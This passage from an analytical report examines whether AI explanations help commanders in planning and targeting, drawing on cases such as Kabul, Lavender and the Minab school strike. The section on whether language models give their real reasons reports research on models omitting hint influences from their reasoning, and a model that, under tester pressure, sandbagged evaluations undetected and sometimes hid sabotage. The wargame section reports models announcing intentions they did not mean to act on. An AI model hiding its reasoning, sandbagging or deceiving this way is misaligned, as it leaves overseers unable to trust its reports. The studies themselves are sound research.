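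Software like this could give a commander a clear and faithful explanation of its status reports. Suppose it shows that 228 of the 240 conditions for the landing are met, and lists the other 12 with the reports behind them. Staff could check every entry, but they would still have to judge whether the 12 matter and whether any condition is missing from the 240.

Other tools write the plan itself. The US Army is experimenting with one, COA-GPT, which generates courses of action. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, leaders can sketch on a shared map to show the software what they want, and soldiers regularly take part in experiments to improve it. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) uses COA-GPT as a case study and warns against relying too much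 on numerical measures. Numbers are easy to display as reasons, so an explanation may emphasise speed and losses and neglect unmeasured effects.

Druce, an AI developer, says in JED's *Speed Alone Won't Bridge the AI Trust Gap* (2025) that when AI generates a course of action, "you don't know what the reasoning process was".

In 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network. Its software agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the agents do not select or strike targets by themselves and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The department also promises to test the system rigorously and reduce "collateral risk", but does not specify what information about civilians commanders will receive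 with each option.

An intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*). The official was talking about agents across the department, many of which staff may build for themselves. If one agent summarises reports, another estimates enemy strength and a third drafts options, the third agent's explanation may leave out a mistake by the first.

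CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues for going further, with smaller staffs that use AI to cut decision times from days to minutes. Smaller headquarters may be harder for an enemy to find and destroy, but they would also have fewer people to check the port's cranes or question a forecast.

The best-documented use of AI in real planning comes from US Forces Japan. *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026) describes how Denzel and other planners there used language models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to work out the command's roles and missions. The models quickly produced several coherent frameworks. Each organised the tasks neatly but failed at a different point, usually because it put one of the command's roles below another.

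The planners compared where the frameworks failed and concluded that no single framework could fit. They recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own priorities. They didn't need explanations from the models to do this. They learned more from several plausible but conflicting answers than they would have from a polished justification of one.

Denzel also saw staffs treat coherent AI recommendations as an acceptable substitute for a decision. He worries that a balanced plan can hide that nobody has chosen which objective matters most. He wants staff to present AI-generated plans with an analysis of where each one fails, so the commander can see which choices remain. This is one planner's account, not an experiment, but it suggests a practical test, which is to ask the staff what the plan sacrifices. If they can't name anything, they probably haven't understood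 it.

### Campaign models that few people have validated

Computer models of war are much older than language models. Probasco and colleagues list several campaign models, including TACWAR, THUNDER and STORM, that combine physical calculations with historical statistics and assumptions. They cite a 2022 literature review by Minguela-Castro, Heradio and Cerrada, which found that researchers had adequately validated few tactical or operational models except those based on physics. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) also cites the review.

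To validate a model, researchers compare its results with what happens in the world. They can fire a missile and measure where it lands, but they can't repeat a campaign. Attribution methods can't replace that comparison. Suppose a simulation assumes that enemy battalions give up after losing 30 per cent of their soldiers, and an attribution method shows that artillery contributed most to the predicted victory. This explanation may describe the simulation accurately even if real battalions would keep fighting after such losses.

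Changing the assumption and rerunning the simulation is more useful. If the chance of success is 70 per cent when enemy battalions give up at 30 per cent losses, and 45 per cent when they hold out until 50 per cent, the commander knows that the forecast depends heavily on enemy morale. The simulation can't show which assumption is right, but the staff can now look for evidence about morale. Probasco and colleagues accept that unvalidated models can help in this way, by structuring decisions and challenging people's assumptions, but they consider overreliance on such models dangerous.

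Their advice to commanders covers a system's scope, its data, and how people work with it. On scope, they want testers to find out where the system fails and tell its users. A model that recognises flooded buildings in Houston may not recognise them in Germany. They also advise commanders to scrutinise predictions about people more than predictions based on physical laws. Meteorologists understand weather fairly well and have huge amounts of data about it, yet they can forecast it reliably only about a week ahead. A system that predicts uprisings may have data on a few hundred past cases at most, and much of its other data may come from social media, which is a poor guide to what people will do.

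Probasco and colleagues think a trained intelligence officer might responsibly use a language model to summarise reports, because the officer can notice errors and missing information. They think a senior commander without that background should not rely on the same tool.

CSET recommends that commanders set conditions for when and where a unit may use a system, and that operators train and qualify on it. It also recommends that units go through continuous certification, appoint an officer for responsible AI, and record incidents and harm. None of these five recommendations requires an explanation of each output, so the advice is closer to Wood's emphasis on trained people than to the legal argument for reasons.

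Some planning tools are easier to certify than others. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) examines two possible uses of AI, supplying ammunition to artillery units and planning daily air missions, a process that now takes 72 hours. A unit can compare forecast ammunition use with actual use every day. It could also collect hundreds of results for short-term forecasts about the enemy, such as whether a brigade will move within a week, but not for forecasts about how a war will end.

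### Do language models give their real reasons?

A language model can write several paragraphs explaining why it recommended one port over another, but Probasco and colleagues warn that such models sometimes invent justifications that match what the user expects.

Researchers can't read a model's true reasons directly, but they can plant one and see whether the model admits to it. A typical test has four steps:

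1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a note that a professor chose C.
3. If the model changes its answer to C, the hint probably caused the change.
4. They read the model's written reasoning to see whether it mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one set of prompts, they arranged the example questions so that the correct answer was always A. The models became more likely to answer A to new questions. Of 426 explanations that supported such answers, only one mentioned the pattern.

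Later models wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. Anthropic's researchers tested two of these models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. Claude's explanations were longer on average when they left out the hint, so a commander shouldn't treat a detailed explanation as a sign of honesty.

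OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) measured how well an observer could detect a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. Across 13 evaluations, observers could monitor the newest models fairly well, though not perfectly, and reading the reasoning worked much better than watching only the model's actions. In the two cases studied, further training did little harm to monitoring on average. On some questions with hints, however, the reasoning became shorter during training and revealed less.

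The trend worsened in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately perform badly on evaluations without being caught and could sometimes hide sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's technical documentation, which calls the decrease "substantial".

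OpenAI adds that most of these results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary text, and found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. The results still make Astra's written reasoning weaker evidence of what produced a campaign plan, but they don't show that Astra would misreport its reasons for the plan.

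Future models may show even less of their reasoning. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which can repeat steps of a calculation inside the network without writing them down. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody can read a model's reasoning.

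Planning staff could run the hint test themselves. They could submit the same scenario twice, once with a note that the general prefers the northern port. If the recommendation switches to the north and the stated reasons include only tides and roads, the staff know the explanation left something out. They would need to repeat the test many times, because a model's answers can vary by chance. The test can detect only the influences that the staff think to plant.

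Staff can still use an explanation that may be unfaithful. If an explanation includes the claim that the port can unload 2,000 tonnes a day, they can check that figure whether or not it influenced the recommendation. Staff are safer treating the explanation as a list of claims to verify than as a record of how the model reached its answer.

### Language models in wargames

Early experiments gave grounds to distrust both the decisions of language models and their stated reasoning. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models each run simulations in which eight imaginary countries dealt with one another for 14 days. All five models escalated conflicts to some extent, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models had to write down their reasoning, which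 sometimes justified escalation by appealing to deterrence or the value of striking first. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

Newer models plan further ahead, but they have not clearly become more restrained. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three of them play national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in nearly every game. The models also sometimes announced intentions they didn't plan to act on. The scenarios put them under severe pressure, and a game without real deaths may encourage any player to take risks.

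*From Strategy to Code* reports a test by NATO's Joint Warfare Centre of whether language models could run a structured wargame, including applying the rules and controlling one of the sides. When the AI played a complete game alone, it told a coherent story but made critical procedural mistakes. When it worked with people, it was good at teaching the rules but less accurate at applying them. An officer who judged the game by its story might have missed the mistakes. An officer could also miss an error in a well-written plan, such as a battalion crossing a bridge that was destroyed earlier in the plan.

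### Should a commander follow a strategy nobody can explain?

In 1863, during the American Civil War, General Grant decided to leave his supply lines behind and attack the city of Vicksburg from the rear. General Sherman thought the plan reckless but followed orders, and the city fell. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) expect advanced AI to propose plans that look just as strange to today's commanders. Hill teaches at the US Army War College, and Blair is an officer at US Army Cyber Command.

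Hill and Blair argue that AI which learns by playing against itself can find strategies no person would think of. In a Go match against the champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo made a move that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as decisive. They think that the more original a strategy is, the harder it will be to understand at first. An explanation simple enough for a commander may then be false, like explaining presents with a story about Santa Claus. Commanders who insist on understanding every plan could lose to an enemy who doesn't insist on it. Hill and Blair cite a Carnegie Endowment simulation of a crisis over Taiwan, in which leaders slowed their decisions by questioning the AI's logic.

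One proposal is to compare the recommendations of several independently developed AI systems instead of relying on explanations. If the recommendations are similar, the commander has some reason to trust them. If they differ, people examine why. The idea comes from artillery, where crews fire only when separate calculations match closely enough.

The proposal would catch some errors, but agreement between systems is weaker evidence for a plan than for a firing calculation. As with intelligence sources, agreement is little evidence if the systems share a mistake, such as the same wrong belief about enemy morale. Artillery crews also understand the physics behind their calculations, and an observer can see where the first shell lands.

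The comparison with Go has a similar weakness. AlphaGo played a huge number of games, each with a clear winner, so its developers had good evidence of its skill before anyone understood that move. No planning system has a comparable record in real campaigns. Vicksburg is a selective example, since people remember it as brilliant partly because it worked. Sherman also knew Grant and could argue with him about the plan.

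Whether a strategy is "superior" depends on what it is meant to achieve. In Go, both players want only to win. In a war, one plan might end the fighting a week sooner but destroy a city's power supply, while under another the city might be protected but more soldiers might die. Denzel argues that algorithms can't discover which objective should come first, because a commander has to choose it. A system can only find the best plan for priorities that somebody has already, perhaps unknowingly, given it.

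Commanders also face a more specific legal difficulty, because they must estimate an attack's military advantage to judge its proportionality. If nobody understands how bombing a particular railway yard contributes to the plan, the commander has no honest basis for estimating that advantage. Even if three systems all rated the bombing as useful, the commander would still not know what it was meant to achieve.

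This leaves some room for Hill and Blair's position. A commander doesn't need to know how software came up with the northern port, just as Sherman didn't need to know how Grant had thought of his route. The staff can check the port's capacity, identify what the plan assumes about the enemy, and decide which events would make them call it off. They can also start with a step they can reverse, such as moving ships nearby. A plan they can't examine even in these ways is much harder to justify, especially at levels of command where they have days to examine it.

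### What a plan must show about civilians

Most systems for estimating civilian harm assess one strike at a time. Quinn and colleagues, for instance, list collateral damage among the conditions for a single strike. A campaign plan can include hundreds of strikes, and its explanation needs to show their combined effects.

An explanation of a plan should start with where the plan assumes civilians will be. Suppose a port has 100,000 residents and the planning software assumes that 70 per cent will leave before the landing. It estimates an average of 0.5 civilian deaths per strike, or 60 from 120 strikes. If only 40 per cent leave, 60,000 people remain instead of 30,000, and the expected total rises to about 120 if the danger grows in proportion. This error won't average out over many strikes, because the same assumption affects all of them. The commander should therefore see the 70 per cent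 figure, the evidence for it and how expected deaths change if it is wrong.

The explanation should also identify hospitals, schools, cultural sites and other protected places that the plan could affect, and give the date when staff last updated the list. A list of fixed buildings may omit a sports hall where families have started to shelter. Additional Protocol I gives special protection to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, and forbids attacking drinking-water installations to deny civilians water. The explanation should point out any route or target near these places, so that the commander does not have to search the map for them.

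Some of the worst effects may appear only when planners combine several actions. For example, a plan might disable an electrical substation to stop enemy trains, but the substation also powers the city's water pumps and its main hospital. The hospital has generator fuel for three days, and another part of the plan closes the road used for fuel deliveries for ten days. A different office reviewed each action and found it acceptable, but together the actions could leave the hospital without power for a week.

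To reveal this, software needs information about how power, water, roads and hospitals depend on one another. If it lacks that information, the explanation should include a written note such as "Effects on the hospital's power not assessed." A display that shows zero expected deaths because nobody modelled the hospital would be worse than no estimate.

Finally, the commander needs to see how a less harmful version of the plan would affect the operation. A counterfactual explanation could show that leaving the substation alone would delay the landing by two days, or that opening the fuel road for one night would let the hospital refill its tanks without delaying the landing. The commander could then judge whether saving two days justifies the risk to the city, and would have little reason to refuse the fuel convoy.

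## Would explanations have prevented recorded harm to civilians?

An explanation can prevent a mistaken strike only if it gives new information to someone who can still stop it. How often that is the case depends on how strikes come to harm civilians, which researchers have studied in detail, though mostly in wars that began before armed forces used much AI.

### Twelve pathways to harm

Much of this research comes from Larry Lewis and his colleagues at CNA, an American non-profit research organisation. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* summarises their analysis of more than 2,000 incidents from 20 years of military operations. Every incident involved at least one of 12 "pathways to harm". Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, group the main mechanisms under two causes. Misidentification is when a force attacks civilians it mistakes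 for a military target, and collateral damage is when it attacks a real military target and harms civilians nearby.

The last column of the table is an inference, because Lewis and Ilachinski discuss how AI in general could reduce harm, not how explanations could.

| Mechanism | Example | What an explanation could add |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification from appearance or behaviour | Children digging in a road look like people burying a bomb | The grounds for the label and the most likely innocent alternative |
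| Misidentification from mixed-up information | A drone crew follows a fighter's car, loses it, and picks up a family's car | When the crew lost sight of the car, and why they think this is the same one |
| Collateral damage to people nobody noticed | A family is hiding in a building | The date of the casualty estimate, and a note that nobody could see inside |
| Collateral damage to people who arrive late | A car enters the area seconds before impact | Very little |
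| Collateral damage from unexpected effects | Explosives stored at the target blow up | What the estimate assumed about the building's contents |
| Collateral damage the commander accepted | The commander expects deaths and judges them proportionate | The value the software gave to the target, and why |

Misidentification caused about half of the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Between 2006 and 2008, US and allied forces there assumed they were attacking the right people and harming civilians nearby, and their attempts to reduce the harm didn't work. Precise weapons, for example, don't protect civilians whom a force has mistaken for its target.

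Explanations could help most with misidentification, where someone has drawn a wrong conclusion from evidence that another person could re-examine. But looking again matters more than knowing the reasons for the first conclusion. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a real operation in which a helicopter crew thought two people digging might be planting a bomb. The crew had no pressing need to fire, so they moved to a different angle and saw that the two people were children.

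Some harm comes from policy, and explaining a target would not affect it. Soldiers at checkpoints used green lasers to warn approaching drivers. Some drivers took green to mean "go", and the soldiers shot at them for not stopping. In Afghanistan, some air strikes that began in self-defence continued after the danger had passed. Commanders reduced the harm from those strikes by changing their guidance. Harm to civilians there fell by 20 per cent within a year of a set of changes that included new rules for air strikes and checkpoints.

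Missing data is a more common problem. According to CNA, most of the incidents involved gaps in what the force knew about civilians in the area. Military databases focus on threats, so an analyst may have a long file on a suspected weapons store and nothing on the clinic next door. An explanation that covers only the data in the file can make this worse, because every reason it gives will favour an attack.

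CNA argues that AI could at least partly reduce the harm from all 12 pathways. It suggests software that warns of people entering the target area, compares new images with those used for the casualty estimate, detects when a crew is following the wrong vehicle, and recognises symbols such as the red cross. These ideas are sensible, but Lewis and Ilachinski used their own judgement to match tools to problems and did not test whether the tools work. The Australian armed forces have tried symbol recognition in field experiments.

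Most of these tools also give warnings rather than explanations. A warning such as "Two people have entered the yard" gives the officer new information about the yard, which the officer needs whether or not anyone can explain why the software nominated the building as a target.

Explanations could prevent only some incidents, even among those that begin with a misidentification. Suppose 50 of 100 incidents began that way, and in 30 of those the force already had evidence that the identification was wrong. If a good display would have shown that evidence in 20 of the 30, and reviewers had enough time and authority to act in ten of the 20, explanations could have prevented at most ten incidents. Nobody has published real figures for these steps, so individual cases are the best available guide.

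### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Afghanistan, a US drone destroyed a car in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military announced that it had stopped a suicide bomber on his way to the airport, but the driver was an aid worker.

People made this mistake, and they could have explained their reasons. They had watched the car for about eight hours, and its stops and cargo seemed to fit an attack they were expecting. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, concluded that confirmation bias contributed, meaning that the team read new evidence as support for what they already believed. He also found that a lack of high-resolution video played a role (Margulies, 2023, *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*).

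Lewis and Ilachinski identify a gap in the evidence. One of the car's stops was reportedly at the office of the driver's aid organisation, which was registered with the US Agency for International Development. Targeting staff had a process for linking a car's stops to suspected threats, but none for finding stops that suggested the driver was a civilian. Even a complete and honest summary of the day's movements would therefore have looked suspicious to a commander.

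A more useful explanation would have listed each stop with its address, its known occupant and an innocent reason for going there. If the list had identified one stop as an aid organisation's office, someone might have phoned the office. But the list could have identified it only if the office was in a database the team could search.

The team had hours to check an address, and the commander could have held fire. But they feared another attack on the airport, where a bomber had killed about 180 people three days earlier, so waiting seemed dangerous. A fuller account of the driver's day would not have helped in the last minutes. Said reported that the video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the strike, although he thought a viewer could easily have missed it. An automatic warning about the child might have stopped the attack, even if everyone still believed the driver was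 a bomber.

An AI system trained to look for the same signs could have made the same mistake and produced a similar list of reasons. Lewis and Ilachinski think AI could have helped if it had given the team information about civilian life in the area, warned of people near the car, or paused the attack when it detected them.

### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's military has used several AI-supported systems in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender reportedly rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Most of the public information about Lavender comes from unnamed intelligence officers, and the military disputes important parts of it.

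The main press account is an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published in April 2024 by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90 per cent of the labels were right, and the army then approved wide use of the lists. Officers did not have to find out why the software had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was a man.

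The Israeli military gave a different account, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is only a database for comparing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must independently verify each target, and that officers assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each one. It has been more open about the Gospel. In 2023, it said that the system produces recommendations for a human analyst, and that the goal is for the recommendation to match the analyst's own identification completely.

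Both accounts could be partly true, since a rule may require independent checks that a busy officer doesn't carry out. A high rate of agreement between the Gospel and its analysts wouldn't show whether the analysts made those checks, because the rate could be high if they carefully checked good recommendations or if they quickly approved everything.

If the officers' account is right, reviewers saw very little that could reveal a mistake. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Many of these people were men, so checking the target's sex would not have caught the errors. An explanation such as "phone linked to a Hamas member" might have helped reviewers catch them, if the display also included the date of the link and a warning that the phone could have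 a new owner.

Feature attributions would have been less reliable. Lavender reportedly used frequent changes of address as one sign that a man was a militant. This may have helped to identify militants before the war, but the fighting soon forced most of Gaza's population to move, often several times. An explanation could accurately show that changes of address had raised a man's rating, but only a reviewer who considered the displacement would realise how little this now meant.

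The length of review was partly a choice. Fifty officers working eight hours a day could have spent ten minutes on each of 37,000 names in about 15 days. Ten minutes may not be enough to verify that someone is a fighter, but it would have been enough to find out whether a phone had changed hands. The officers would also have needed permission to reject names, and Abraham's sources described pressure to produce more targets.

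Explanations of Lavender's ratings would not have addressed another cause of death in his account, the number of civilians the army allowed to be killed in each strike. The officers said that in the early weeks this limit was 15 or 20 for a strike on a single junior militant. If so, many civilians could have died in attacks on people whom Lavender had identified correctly, and a commander would have needed to question the limit itself to prevent those deaths.

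### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which searched drone footage. The fullest public account of its role in the Iran war is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. The system now combines more than 150 kinds of data, and staff use it for work ranging from targeting to command and control.

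The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, has demonstrated how Maven identifies a possible target and passes it to military leaders for consideration. Staff used to do this in eight or nine systems and move information between them by hand. That was slow, but each transfer may have given someone a chance to notice a problem.

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. Multiple sources, describing the war in general, told Lyngaas that Anthropic's language model Claude had helped to sort data and flag potential targets for commanders. In May, it was still unclear whether any AI had contributed to the war's most notorious mistake, made on the first day.

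### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The prosecutor in Minab gave a final count of 156 dead, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents and an unborn child (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Iranian state media said at least 168 children died, Lyngaas reported in May.

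The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Bloomberg's account of how it became a target comes from unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. Other claims have different sources and deserve different amounts of confidence:

| Claim | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| US missiles hit the school | Weapons analysts who studied the fragments, and officials in the investigation | Well supported, though Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility |
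| The main database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Unnamed officials | Press report |
| An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 | Unnamed officials | Press report |
| Some US Central Command staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials | Press report |
| Maven was not at fault | Palantir | Company's claim |
| The United States committed a war crime | A UN fact-finding mission | Finding of "reasonable grounds", not a court judgment |

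The UN mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The legal case for explanations centres on this duty to verify. The mission's report is not binding, but it could help later attempts to hold someone accountable in an international court, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that a White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights". She did not explain how the military had verified the site.

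The database already listed the school as a military building when staff loaded the site into Maven with other potential targets, and the site then emerged as a recommended target for the first day. The public evidence does not show that an AI model made that mistake. AI reportedly contributed by helping staff work faster and giving some of them false confidence. This is based on the officials' account, which outsiders can't check until the Pentagon releases its report.

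A faithful explanation could easily have made things worse. An explanation such as "Recommended because it is a Revolutionary Guard naval facility" would have been an accurate account of why the site was on the list. It would also have fitted the commanders' aims, since the Revolutionary Guard was one of their main targets.

The age of the evidence would have been more useful. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. Images that old would date from about 2019, but commercial images show that the school was separated from the base by 2017 and had brightly painted walls and a football pitch by 2018. Either the military's images were older than reported, or they did include the school and nobody recognised it. In either case, a prominent date could have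 prompted someone to get a new image, but if nobody had recognised the school in the old one, that person would also have needed to look more carefully.

The best evidence against the target was the analyst's note from 2019, but the analyst had logged it in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, so a display could not have included it. The display could still have shown staff which databases the software had not searched. It could also have shown a warning that didn't depend on the note, such as "No review of this site since it was first listed".

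Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding such problems. If staff thought the software was checking the data, they may have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. An explanation of how Maven chose this target wouldn't have corrected that belief. Training could have, and so could an on-screen notice that nobody had checked how old the intelligence was. This supports Wood's view that people need to know a system's limits before they use it.

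Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already caught some anomalies. This suggests a similar check was technically possible before the war. There are no public figures on how many mistakes Palantir's feature finds, misses or wrongly reports.

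*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that another Palantir tool makes operators look for schools, hospitals and housing near a target. Users choose which data sources it covers. A check of this kind might have found the Minab school, which operated openly, if users had included an up-to-date civilian map, but with only military databases it would probably have repeated the old mistake.

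Time was short because political leaders wanted an overwhelming attack, and Maven cut some target-list preparation from hours to minutes. But the school could not move, and the military had listed its site for years, so staff could have checked it long before the war or left it until the second day.

It is less clear whether anyone was responsible for asking about civilians and had the authority to do so. After the Kabul strike, the Biden administration expanded the Pentagon's work on civilian harm. Its 2022 action plan included instructions to use AI tools to reduce the danger to civilians, and the department hired about 166 people for civilian-harm teams, according to Lawfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut these teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from the teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews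 were never mandatory but had become routine.

Bloomberg's sources could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake. The teams usually mapped the civilian surroundings of a target, which at Minab would have meant looking at a walled building with a football pitch. A very simple explanation had a better chance of saving lives here than in the other two cases. A reviewer needed only the dates of the image and the classification, and enough time to ask for a new image.

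### What investigators need afterwards

Explanations can also help after a strike, by helping a force find and correct the cause. Devitt (2022) describes an accident outside war that shows how detailed the records need to be. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona. The car's software identified an object as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before the collision, changed the label to "other" at 1.5 seconds, and sounded an alarm at 0.2 seconds. The human operator had been looking at her phone. Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two people to one and made the safety system less sensitive.

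The timings show several faults. The operator should have been watching the road, but the alarm came too late for anyone to react, and the company had removed the second person who might have been watching. An investigator with only the final label and the operator's statement could have blamed her alone.

For a strike, a useful record would include:

- the nomination exactly as the reviewer saw it, with the dates of the images and reports;
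- the databases that the software searched, and those it could not reach;
- the version of the model and its settings;
- any warnings, and what each person did about them;
- when each reviewer opened and approved the target, with their reasons in their own words.

At Minab, such a record could show whether Maven displayed the age of the images. If it did and nobody read the date, the remedy might be more time or better training. If the date was hidden in a menu, Palantir could change the display. If the software had no date, someone would have to repair the database. Investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but they may not remember weeks later what was on one screen out of a thousand.

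Palantir advertises a "secure digital record of operations" for its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which includes language models. Devitt found nothing in the public material that explains how operators can verify a model's output. Such a record could prove that an officer asked the model a question and accepted the answer, but investigators might still be unable to tell whether the officer had any way to notice that the answer was wrong.

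Armed forces don't always record whether they used AI. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* concerns an American strike that killed a student named Abdul-Rahman. The newspaper and the monitoring group Airwars suggest that he was the first acknowledged civilian victim of an AI-assisted air strike. Central Command said that it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike had used AI, and that it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or the estimate of civilian harm. But it could hardly have checked for a software mistake without knowing whether software had supplied the target.

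Records of many strikes can reveal problems that no single investigation would find. In Afghanistan, the international force kept a spreadsheet with the date, place, unit, type of operation and number of civilians harmed. CNA used such data to calculate the share of strikes that harmed civilians. In January 2011, it noticed that the rates for several types of operation were rising. Headquarters changed how it conducted them, and the rates fell again. A commander needs to know the number of harmful strikes as well as their share, particularly when AI makes it possible to attack more targets. If a force goes from 10 harmful strikes in 1,000 to 30 in 4,000, more civilians suffer, although each strike is on average less likely to harm them.

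A force could add columns to the spreadsheet for the software it used and the explanation that reviewers saw, which would make it close to the incident database that Meerveld and Lindelauf propose. The force would also need reports from people outside the military about who died.

The Pentagon's report on Minab could answer several of these questions, but it may not become public soon. Officials said it had been nearly complete for months. In October, sources said Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days would start only when the Pentagon declared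 the report complete, and in October a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on.
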